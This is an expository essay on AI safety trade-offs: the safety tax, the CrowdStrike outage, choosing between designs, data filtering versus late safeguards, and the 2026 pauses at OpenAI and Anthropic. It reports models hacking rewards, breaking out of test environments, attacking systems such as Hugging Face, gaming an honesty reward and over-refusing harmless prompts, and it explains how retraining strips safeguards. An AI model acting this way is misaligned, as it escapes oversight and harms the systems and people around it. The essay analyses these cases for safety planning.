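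When Huang and colleagues used SafeChain on another model, LIMO32B, it lost accuracy without becoming safer. Its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 49.49% to 41.41%, while its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The harm measure is also crude. One of the paper's examples of a harmful question is a request for a Spanish swear word, which few people would consider as bad as instructions for a weapon.

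Huang and colleagues call the trade-off seemingly unavoidable, but they tested only a simple procedure, in which safety training comes last and includes no reasoning tasks. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several alternatives, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) train on safety and reasoning tasks together and correct each safety update that would harm reasoning.

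Their correction is easiest to see with two parameters. Suppose reasoning improves when the first parameter rises, and the best step for safety is (−3, 4), which lowers the first and raises the second. The method removes the part that works against reasoning and takes the step (0, 4). In general, if *s* is the step for safety and *r* the step for reasoning, and their inner product *s·r* is negative, the method replaces *s* with

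*s* − (*s·r* / |*r*|²) *r*

Sun and colleagues report better safety without loss of general reasoning in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. The mathematical guarantee is only approximate, because it ignores effects that grow with the square of the step size. Some conflict also remains, because the corrected step has a length of 4 instead of 5, so the model learns less about safety from it. To limit this loss, the method uses reasoning examples that conflict as little as possible with the safety training.

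### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Security software has to change often because attackers change their methods, and any change can break a working system. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update to Falcon, a program that protects organisations' computers against attacks. The update made more than 8 million Windows systems restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

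CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the software since February. A new type of detection rule expected 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. This did no harm as long as the rules accepted any value for the 21st input, as all the test rules and the first live ones did. But one of the July rules looked for a specific value, so Falcon tried to read an input that did not exist. Because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike's program for checking new rules before release was also written for 21 inputs.

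The faulty file contained detection rules, which CrowdStrike says are separate from Falcon's AI models. The case is still relevant to AI systems because they run on the same computers as other software. For example, a hospital's screening tool stops working when its computer does, even if the model is good.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, or 34%. The team could measure the outage's effect because it was already scanning hospitals' internet services to detect ransomware. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 were directly related to patient care, including access to scans and fetal monitoring. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than 48. Repairs were slow because somebody had to go to each computer.

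These scans cannot show whether staff worked around the problem or whether any patients were harmed. Some of the outages would probably have happened anyway, but failures of one type of connection to patient records rose from about six a day to 128.

Delaying updates has its own risks. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 exploited a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had already issued a fix. According to *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, admissions at infected hospitals in England fell by 6%, and these hospitals cancelled 13,500 outpatient appointments.

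CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages and lets customers decide when and where to install them. If a hospital with 5,000 computers tries an update on 50 of them for a day, a faulty one stops 50 machines instead of 5,000. However, the other 4,950 remain open to attack for a day longer. The delay is usually worthwhile, but perhaps not when criminals are already exploiting the flaw that the update protects against.

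### New training, old evidence

Retraining keeps a model up to date but makes some of the earlier evidence about it obsolete. In the first two rows of the safety-tax table, reasoning training raised average accuracy by 23 percentage points, while the share of harmful answers rose from 17% to 60%. A developer who had tested safety before this training and only accuracy after it would have released the model with a report showing the higher accuracy and the outdated 17% figure.

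Each retraining also restarts the count of failure-free trials. If the hospital sees 60 life-threatening cases a month and retrains the model every three months, no version reaches the 300 cases needed to support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%.

The hospital can shorten the wait by running each new version on stored records not used to train it. But the patients in old records may no longer resemble current ones, which is usually why the hospital wanted to retrain. It can reuse the evidence about parts that have not changed, so if retraining doesn't change the paging software, the record of delivered alarms is still valid. It has to repeat the model's tests for accuracy, robustness and hidden triggers. Retraining when monitoring shows a real decline probably makes more sense than retraining on a fixed schedule.

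### Four ways to choose between designs

Suppose a hospital has two designs for a new system and has scored both from 0 to 100 on each goal.

| Goal | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95 | 85 |
| Reliability | 95 | 84 |
| Robustness | 95 | 83 |
| Security | 50 | 82 |
| Safety | 90 | 81 |
| Mean | 85 | 83 |

The simplest method is a *weighted sum*, in which each goal's score counts in proportion to the goal's importance. With equal weights of 20%, this is the mean, and A wins. If security gets 25% and the other four goals share the rest equally, B wins by a narrow margin. The decision therefore depends on a five-point difference in the weight of security that few people could justify.

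With *minimum levels*, unlike a weighted mean, a gain on one goal cannot offset a shortfall on another. A minimum of 75 on each goal rules out A and leaves B, as does any common minimum above 50 and up to 81. This result is therefore much less sensitive to the exact minimum than the mean is to the weights. If several designs pass, the hospital still needs another method to choose among them.

A *strict order of priority* ranks the options by the most important goal and uses the next goal only to break a tie. The hospital would choose A if safety came first and B if security did. With this method, even a tiny advantage on the first goal outweighs any loss on the others. Among the five language models in the over-refusal table, somebody who put avoiding unsafe answers first would choose Falcon over Qwen. This would prevent 16 unsafe answers per 10,000 toxic prompts, but Falcon would refuse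 nearly 12 times as many harmless prompts. Somebody who put helpfulness first would choose DeepSeek, which answered 30% of toxic prompts unsafely. Somebody who allowed at most 1% unsafe answers and then looked for the lowest over-refusal would choose Qwen.

The fourth method is to discard every design that another design beats on all goals. The remaining designs form the *Pareto frontier*, which in the same table consists of Qwen, DeepSeek and Falcon. This step needs no weights, and nobody has a good reason to object to it if the scores cover everything that matters. However, it often eliminates few designs. A and B are both on the frontier, since each beats the other on something. If scores were random, a design would beat a given rival on both of two goals a quarter of the time, but on all of five goals only once in 32.

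In practice, people combine these methods. Sun and colleagues use a weighted sum of four safety scores, but they do not let a higher total make up for worse reasoning. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their average and say that some uses may call for unequal weights on the rest. For the hospital, it seems best to remove any design that another beats on every goal, then apply minimum levels, and only then weigh up the remaining designs.

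### Whether the scores can be compared

All this treats an accuracy score of 95 and a security score of 50 as if they were on the same scale. The accuracy score might mean that the system is right in 95% of cases. The security score might mean that it withstood half of the attacks in a test, but a real attacker would use one of the attacks that succeeded.

The ranking also depends on how hard the tests are. If the testers switch to harder attacks, A's security score might fall from 50 to 30 and B's from 82 to 75. A's mean would then be 81 and B's 81.6, so B would rank first even though neither design had changed.

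One solution is to convert everything into a common unit of harm, as in the earlier example of missed patients and false alarms. A weighted sum then has a clear meaning, because each weight measures how bad an outcome is. This works for common errors but not for attacks or rare disasters, whose frequency is hard to estimate.

To set minimum levels, the hospital has to decide what is good enough on each scale, but not how many points of accuracy are worth a point of security. The levels still depend on the test, so "at least 75 for security" means nothing without a description of the attacks. They can also be wasteful. If every minimum is 75, a design that scores 74 on one goal and 99 on the others fails, while one that scores 75 on everything passes. Like fixed recall targets, minimum levels ignore what has to be given up to reach them. They are therefore most useful where the harm is severe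 and hard to estimate.

### Setting a minimum level

A minimum is easier to defend if it follows from the harm the hospital wants to prevent. Suppose no more than 20 of the 200 ill patients may go unnoticed each month, and nurses notice half of the patients the tool misses. The tool may then miss 40, so its recall must be at least 80%. If the hospital cuts the nurses' rounds and they notice only a quarter, the tool may miss no more than 26, and the minimum rises to 87%.

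Another starting point for setting a minimum level is the performance of whatever the new system would replace. If doctors without the system recognise 70% of ill patients in time, a system that recognises fewer would be very hard to justify. The minimum may need to be higher than current performance, because current practice may itself be unacceptable.

The hospital also has to allow for chance. A tool that finds 160 of 200 ill patients in a test has a measured recall of 80%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 85%, so the test doesn't show that the tool meets a minimum of 80%, or even 75%. The hospital can demand a higher measured figure or test on more patients. It should also set minimum levels for groups whose poor results an average could hide. On one benchmark, Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 9% of harmless prompts overall but 16% of those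 that mentioned Jewish people.

### How shortfalls add up

Suppose a team is 95% sure of reaching the minimum on each of the five goals. If the goals are independent, the probability of reaching all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. To be 95% sure of all five, the team would have to be about 99% sure of each.

Shortfalls in the five goals are usually not independent, because one cause can affect several goals. A missing check on laboratory units makes scores wrong, leaves the tool unable to cope with a changed format, and lets an intruder easily suppress alarms. Conflicts between goals make shortfalls less likely to happen together, since a change that helps a team reach one minimum may make it miss another. The probability of reaching every minimum would be 95% if the five shortfalls always happened together and 75% if no two ever did.

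Without an assumption of independence, the joint probability therefore lies between 75% and 95%, and the usual figure of 77% is close to the worst case. But a high joint probability can be misleading, because when shortfalls occur together, safeguards meant to compensate for one another fail at the same time. In July 2024, for example, some hospitals lost the use of patient records, scans and monitoring systems on the same day.

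### Who should decide

NIST says that analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but not how to resolve it. That depends on the values at stake, and NIST wants people to decide in a transparent and justifiable way. It also leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement, but is less clear about whose. It says that everyone who builds or uses the system shares responsibility, and it wants a broad set of interested parties to inform the decision. This is sensible but doesn't help when they disagree.

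Anthropic decided on its own to block nearly all biology queries at the launch of Fable 5. Its published reasons were that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone. The block also affected users with harmless questions. As of September 2026, they also pay for some requests that Anthropic's biology classifiers block before the model has answered. Yet users should not decide alone, because a biological attack would mostly hurt people who had never used the model. Anthropic, meanwhile, has a commercial interest in launching early. When most of those at risk have no part in the sale, there is a good case for a public authority to set the minimum.

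In the hospital, missed illnesses harm patients, and false alarms create extra work for doctors and nurses. The supplier's engineers are affected by neither, but they know which combinations of recall and false alarms are possible. They should present these combinations to a group that includes patients and ward staff. The managers accountable for the result should make the final choice and write down their reasons.

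## The case for setting the goals at the start of a project

Leslie tells public-sector teams to make ethics and safety "a first priority" and to build them into every stage of a project. For high-risk systems, Article 15 of the AI Act makes part of this a legal duty. The general claim is that a team must prioritise the five goals from the start because it cannot add them properly later. Whether this is true depends on what "from the start" means:

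- *Fixed:* the team settles every requirement and safeguard before it builds anything, and then keeps to them.
- *Revisable:* the team writes requirements, a test plan and stopping conditions before it builds anything, and revises them when it learns something new.
- *Considered:* the team discusses the five goals early on but commits itself to nothing.

Under the fixed reading, taken literally, a hospital would choose the alarm threshold for its screening tool at the start of the project and never change it. Under the revisable reading, it would write down a minimum recall, how it will measure recall, and what result would lead it to abandon the tool. Under the considered reading, it would only record in the minutes of its first meeting that everyone thought missing patients was a serious problem.

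The argument for starting early has four premises:

1. Early choices limit what the team can achieve later.
2. Changing those choices later costs more than making them well at the start.
3. The team knows enough at the start to choose well.
4. Goals without a written requirement lose to goals that somebody measures.

The fixed reading holds only if the third premise is entirely true, because a team shouldn't freeze requirements before it knows which ones are right. The fourth premise is the reason to write requirements down instead of just talking about them.

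### What each stage settles

The first premise is truer of some stages than of others.

| Stage | A choice the hospital makes | Goals it mainly limits | Changing it a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | Whether to predict the diagnosis or the need for treatment | Accuracy, safety | Doctors relabel old records and the supplier retrains |
| Data collection | Which patients and readings to record, and with what proof of origin | Robustness, security | Partly impossible |
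| Model choice | Its own model or one from an outside provider | Security, reliability | A new model and new tests |
| Training | What to reward, and whether to include altered inputs | Robustness, safety | Retraining |
| Testing | Which records to keep out of training | Evidence about all five | Months of collecting new records |
| Deployment | Threshold, permissions and fallback | Safety, security | Hours or days |
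| Monitoring | Which outcomes to record after the tool has given a score | Reliability | Quick, but with no baseline from the past |

Data collection is the clearest case. If staff didn't record last year which patients received treatment because of an alarm, the hospital can't reliably reconstruct that information now at any price. A supplier that has trained on every record the hospital owns has none left for a fair test, so the hospital has to wait for new patients. Evidence of reliability, such as 3,000 alarms without a loss, takes months to collect, so a hospital that first asks for it in the month of the launch must either postpone or launch without the evidence.

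The alarm threshold, on the other hand, is a number in a settings file that the hospital can change in an afternoon. Spending months on it before there is a model would be a mistake.

The self-assessments that Leslie wants teams to log at each stage preserve the reasons for each choice, though they don't make any choice easier to reverse. If a team logs that the training data include no children because the hospital had no children's clinic, the people who take over such a clinic three years later will know what to check.

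Some choices become harder to change once a system is in use. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes this problem. *Technical debt* is the future work a team takes on when it chooses a quick solution now. In ordinary software, much of this debt is in the code, where programmers have tools to find it, but in machine learning a lot of it is in the data and in the connections between systems. A model learns from all its inputs together, so removing one can change the weight it gives to all the others.

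They also warn about *undeclared consumers*, people or programs that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. The hospital's bed planners, for example, might start using the risk scores to forecast how many beds they need. If the supplier later rescales the scores and adjusts the alarm threshold to match, the alarms still work but the bed forecasts become wrong. The hospital could prevent this with a list of who may read the scores, which takes an hour to write before launch and perhaps weeks to reconstruct afterwards.

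However, technical debt can be worth taking on, as Sculley and colleagues acknowledge. A hospital that tries a tool for three months without letting it affect treatment doesn't need the same foundations as one that will rely on it for ten years.

### Filtering training data against removing knowledge afterwards

Language models allow a more direct comparison of early and late safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build models with little knowledge of the kind of biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They focused on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers can't recall these models after release or monitor how people use them.

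Their early safeguard was to keep the relevant text out of the training data. They compiled a list of terms from 24,453 specialist documents and searched the training data for documents with at least two of these terms. In the main phase of training, they removed all such documents, 8.42% of the total. In a shorter final phase, they again removed all of them for one version of the model (9.36%), but for another they removed only those that a small classifier also judged to be relevant (4.96%). The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing used for training. They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

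The late safeguard was *circuit breaking*, applied to the model trained on unfiltered data. This additional training scrambles the model's internal signals only when it processes dangerous text.

As long as nobody tampered with the models, the two safeguards worked about equally well. With either one, the models answered far fewer test questions about this kind of biology correctly, and their performance on other subjects changed little. Circuit breaking was slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering was slightly better when the model had to assess each answer without seeing the others.

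The difference appeared when O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology, in about 10,000 steps. The filtering still held up, whereas earlier studies had needed only a few hundred steps or fewer to undo safeguards that were added late. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, but it did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models. An organisation that adapts a downloaded model to its own documents could therefore remove a safeguard without meaning to.

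But filtered models still answered well when the question included a passage containing the answer, which circuit breaking mostly prevented. Web search could therefore undermine filtering by supplying such passages. Combining the two safeguards gave the best protection overall, but every combination failed against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

Acting early also did not guarantee success. O'Brien and colleagues expected false information about dangerous biology, mixed into the final phase of training, to protect the models further. Instead, it often made the filtered models better at the test questions. The researchers suspect that biology-related text helped the models guess.

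These results may not generalise. The study compares two methods, so it can't separate the effect of timing from that of the method, and a better late method might do much better than circuit breaking. The models were small, and the researchers stopped training once the models reached 50% on a public test of this biology. The test questions are only a stand-in for real danger, and they were easy to game. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so the researchers had to discard many questions. Resistance to retraining also matters much less to a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

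*Safety Pretraining* (2025), by Maini and colleagues, also changes the training data, but it rewrites harmful text as well as filtering it. In one format, a language model turns a passage into a conversation between a parent and a child of about 12. The parent has to keep all the original ideas, explain why they are sensitive, and say nothing that would be harmful out of context. Rewriting seems better suited to hateful or violent material, which a model needs to understand to respond sensibly, than to laboratory methods that are safer for it not to know. O'Brien and colleagues list the study among those on models with fewer than two billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the approach works for large ones.

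Adding safeguards early may also preserve more of a model's abilities. Safety training at the end can badly damage a model's reasoning, as the "safety tax" experiments in the previous section showed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic documents to the original training data improved a model's alignment (how far it behaves as people intend) with only a marginal effect on its general abilities. This complemented later safety training but didn't replace it.

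### Do late changes cost more?

Filtering the training data adds less than 1% to the computation needed to train a model if the developer decides on it beforehand. Deciding afterwards means training the model again, which takes over 100 times as much computation as the filtering. Most developers would probably leave the finished model as it is and filter the data for the next one.

In *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), the software engineer Barry Boehm published a curve showing that the cost of correcting a mistake in the requirements rises with every phase of a project. In large projects, a correction after delivery could cost about 100 times as much as one made while the team was still writing the requirements, a ratio now well known in software engineering. In small projects, the ratio was closer to five. The curve has since been used to argue for many kinds of early reviews and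 planning methods.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) looked for this effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, in what they believed was the largest study of the question at the time. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, they report that resolving an issue in a later phase did not consistently or substantially take more effort than resolving it soon after it arose. They conclude that the effect is not the same in all projects and that a method for catching problems earlier won't necessarily save more effort than it takes.

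The two results contradict each other less than they seem to. Boehm's highest ratios came from large projects at a time when changing a program was slow and expensive. Neither he nor Menzies and colleagues studied trained models, for which a late change may require new data. More importantly, Menzies and colleagues measured the effort of resolving an issue, not the harm it did in the meantime. Adding the missing unit check to the hospital's tool might take a programmer a day whether it is done before launch or two years later, but measuring only that effort leaves out the patients whom the tool missed in those two years.

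A project can also spend too much on problems that never arise. If a safeguard costs 1 unit now and *R* units later, and the probability that the hospital will need it is *q*, waiting has an expected cost of *qR*. Adding the safeguard now is therefore cheaper in expectation if *q* is above 1/*R*.

| Cost of the late change, compared with acting now | Acting now is cheaper if the chance of needing it is above |
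|---|---|
| The same | Never cheaper |
| Twice as much | 50% |
| 5 times | 20% |
| 100 times | 1% |

If there is a 10% chance that the hospital will take over a children's clinic, the hospital should wait if adapting the tool later would cost five times as much, but collect data on children now if it would cost 100 times as much. This comparison counts only the cost of the work. If the need might go unnoticed and harm patients before anyone acts, the hospital has to include that harm, *H*, and should act early when *q*(*R* + *H*) > 1. For the unit check, *R* is 1 and *H* could be very large, so acting early is right even if Menzies and colleagues are correct about effort.

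The second premise is therefore true of pretraining data but often false of ordinary code, so it does not justify a rule for every decision in a project.

### What a team can know at the start

Training a model is the only way to find out whether a tool can find 80% of ill patients with only 490 false alarms, because that depends on how much information the readings contain. A hospital that sets the minimum share of patients to find at 95% before training a model may reject a tool that would have saved lives. If it sets the minimum at 60%, it may accept a poor tool when a good one was possible.

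The hospital could learn more from a prototype, such as a simple model trained on old records and run for two months without showing anyone the scores. It might find that a third of patients have no lactate value, or that the value usually arrives after the doctor has decided. Either finding would change the requirements, and discussion at the first meeting would not have revealed it. If the prototype seems to work, the hospital might put it straight into service without the safeguards it was allowed to omit. The hospital can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand what the prototype may be used for and when it will be switched off.

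In a staged release, the hospital introduces the finished tool on a few wards first. Like CrowdStrike's staged updates, this limits the damage from a serious flaw, but rare problems take longer to appear. If these wards have 1,000 of the hospital's 10,000 monthly patients, a flaw that affects one patient in 5,000 has about an 18% chance of appearing there in the first month, compared with 86% if the whole hospital used the tool. A staged release can therefore expose common problems while few patients are affected, but a first month without problems is only weak evidence that the tool has no rare ones.

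OpenAI works in stages for a similar reason. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three: research in isolated environments, use by its own employees, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review to move from one to the next. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains how the company planned to release Astra, a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems. Its most advanced cybersecurity abilities would go first to a small group of testers, then to more people working on defence. OpenAI expected the safeguards to obstruct legitimate work more than it ultimately wanted, and planned to adjust them with experience.

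A team can set some conditions long before it knows the details. An earlier version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares three AI developers' policies, notes that the policies state when the developer would halt development and that the developers may update them as they learn more. OpenAI, for example, first published its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for dangerous capabilities, in 2023. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the capability levels to two, High and Critical, and requires safeguards for Critical systems during development as well as before release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), when OpenAI thought in August 2026 that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, it slowed the model's development, as the framework required.

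The framework was useful but incomplete. Within two weeks, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company needed a broader approach. During a cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though Astra was not involved.

### Repairs that work late

Some safeguards are as good late as early, and a few are only possible late. *Recalibration* corrects a model's probabilities to fit new patients without retraining the model. In a bad winter, 4% of the hospital's patients might have the condition instead of 2%. The tool's probabilities are then too low, and the hospital can correct them using odds, the probability of being ill divided by the probability of being healthy:

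new odds = old odds × (4/96) / (2/98)

This roughly doubles the odds. A patient whom the tool gave a 1% probability now has one of about 2.02%, which is just above the alarm threshold of 1/51, or 1.96%. Without the correction, the tool would have stayed silent. The formula assumes that ill and healthy patients have the same kinds of readings as before and that only their proportions have changed. If that is doubtful, the hospital can estimate a more flexible correction from recent cases, usually with two numbers:

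new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds

As long as *b* is positive, neither correction changes how the model ranks the patients. Recalibration therefore can't improve the AUROC. It also can't make the tool suitable for two-year-olds, because a model trained only on adults ranks them in the wrong order.

Restricting what a language model may do also works late in a project, as with the discharge letters. Even robustness can sometimes improve after training, as when researchers added a filter to an existing image classifier.

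In OpenAI's tests, Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity requests that were designed to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs when it was supposed to solve a task, and Astra never did. OpenAI attributes the improvement to work that ranged from interventions in pretraining to more careful grading later on, so we can't tell from these figures how much the late work achieved alone.

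Many late repairs depend on early decisions. The hospital can recalibrate its alarm only if it has recorded which patients turned out to be ill, including those who triggered no alarm. Restricting a language model's permissions is much easier if separate software checks every action than if the model has direct access to every system. It seems more useful to ask at the start which repairs the design will allow than to try to make repairs unnecessary.

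### Why unmeasured goals lose

A team that has to reach a recall of 80% by June will probably reach it. If nobody has set a limit on how late an alarm may arrive, even a careful team may reach the target by waiting for one more laboratory result, which will make the alarms accurate but less useful. Similarly, a flattering version of GPT-4o passed OpenAI's checks because the company had no test for flattery.

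Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a more detailed example. The company trains its models with reinforcement learning in environments, which are tasks with an automatic score. If the scoring has a flaw, the model may learn to cheat. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Its reviewers also dismissed some warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use too long.

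To find out what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its isolated environment, attacked other systems, and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's released models behaved as badly. Anthropic assessed its own models, and the experiment used a high concentration of flawed environments, so it doesn't show how much harm a few flaws do in normal training. It does suggest that unchecked training tasks can affect safety as well as quality.

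Measuring a goal has its own risks. Anthropic added a reward for honesty to the training of Claude Mythos Preview, and the model learned to earn it by piling on disclaimers. A requirement works better if the team checks it in more than one way and keeps at least one of the checks out of training.

The team should also choose its tests before it sees the results. Suppose a useless tool has a 5% chance of passing any given test by luck. If the supplier can run ten independent tests and report only those the tool passes, it has about a 40% chance of getting at least one pass to report. This risk is perhaps the best reason for a written test plan, and it exists even when the team knows very little about the final system.

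The events of 2026 are fairly strong evidence against the considered reading. OpenAI and Anthropic had both thought about safety for years and already had relevant safeguards. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but they weren't active in the test. Anthropic found that its models had accessed real computer systems during outside evaluations because someone had mistakenly left an internet connection open. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A requirement that covered every place where the models ran would have been more useful than a general concern for safety.

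### The pauses of 2026

Both companies then stopped some of their work to add safeguards. The companies themselves have described most of these pauses. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI also paused for 11 days after a model in training used a network configuration flaw to get limited internet access. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports the most recent delay.

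| Time in 2026 | Company | What it stopped or undid | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Training of Mythos Preview after signs of cheating | Three days of training undone |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | About a month |
| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Longer than two weeks |
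| Summer | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| From 20 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| From November | Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the model activity being monitored. During its April freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. It also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. It traced this to misconfigurations, and traced other problems to messy code that had accumulated over time. This is technical debt in almost exactly Sculley's sense. In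 a separate effort that also began in April, about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work.

These pauses show that late work can be disruptive, but not that early work would have been less so, because nobody knows what the early work would have required. If OpenAI had started the same monitoring a year earlier with the same relative computing overhead, it would have used as much computing as 2.4 months of the monitored activity, which is more than a two-week pause. This comparison leaves out idle researchers, the harm to Hugging Face and the damage to OpenAI's reputation, any of which could reverse the result, so it shows only that the advantage of starting early isn't obvious.

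Early work might also have gone into the wrong safeguards, because models were less capable a year before and designers would have had to guess what later ones would try. But some of the failures were ordinary. Checking whether a test environment has an internet connection takes no special foresight, and Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of protection where it needed several. The case for early work is much stronger for such basic checks than for defences against abilities that no model had yet shown.

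The delay in November is different because Anthropic raised its standard before the training run began, not in response to an incident. ABC News reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Still, part of the work came late. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its existing systems. The company also now assesses major new training methods for safety before using them, which is closer to doing the work early.

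A company that stops alone may lose ground to competitors. OpenAI gave this as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The concern is reasonable, but it also gives both companies an interest in describing their pauses as costly. Neither has published a figure that outsiders could check.

### Safety cases for training

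OpenAI drew on these incidents in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), which says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally, these would be *safety cases*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them.

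卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese article on OpenAI's training safety guidelines, describes their procedure for training runs. The team responsible for a run writes the safety case. Another person then looks for gaps in it, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissenting report, and the team has to respond. Several senior leaders review the result, and each can veto the run. If nobody answers an urgent safety alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run when a new security flaw or similar discovery undermines the safety case.

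This is close to the revisable reading. The team has to make its argument before training, the conditions for stopping are clear in advance, and new information can invalidate an earlier approval. OpenAI expects the guidelines to change, and describes full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. OpenAI's own leaders hold the vetoes, and they have commercial reasons to let a run continue.

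### Which reading survives

The fixed reading fails because the third premise is false for many of a team's decisions. The hospital cannot know the best threshold before it has a model, and a threshold that was right in summer may be wrong in a bad winter. The considered reading is too weak to prevent the failures of 2026. The revisable reading avoids both problems, but the reasons for it are stronger for some decisions than for others.

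For the screening tool, the hospital should settle the following before anyone trains a model:

- what the tool should predict, and which patients it is for
- which records nobody may use for training
- what to record about patients with and without an alarm, and who may read the scores
- the minimum recall, how to measure it, and the result at which the project stops

The project team can wait until it has seen a prototype to decide the exact threshold, the type of model and the design of the alarm screen. A small project with little potential for harm can do much less planning at the start, as Leslie also accepts.

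The most serious objection to revisable requirements is that people will revise them whenever they become inconvenient. Suppose the tool reaches a recall of 78% and the minimum is 80%. After so much work, lowering the minimum to 78% seems reasonable. Three more reductions of the same size would bring it to 72%, and the tool would be allowed to miss 56 ill patients a month instead of 40, without anyone having decided that this was acceptable. The hospital can guard against this by lowering the minimum only when it has learned something about the patients or the ward, such as that nurses catch more of the missed cases than it had assumed, and not just because the tool fell short. Someone outside the project should approve each change after seeing both the original minimum and the latest one.
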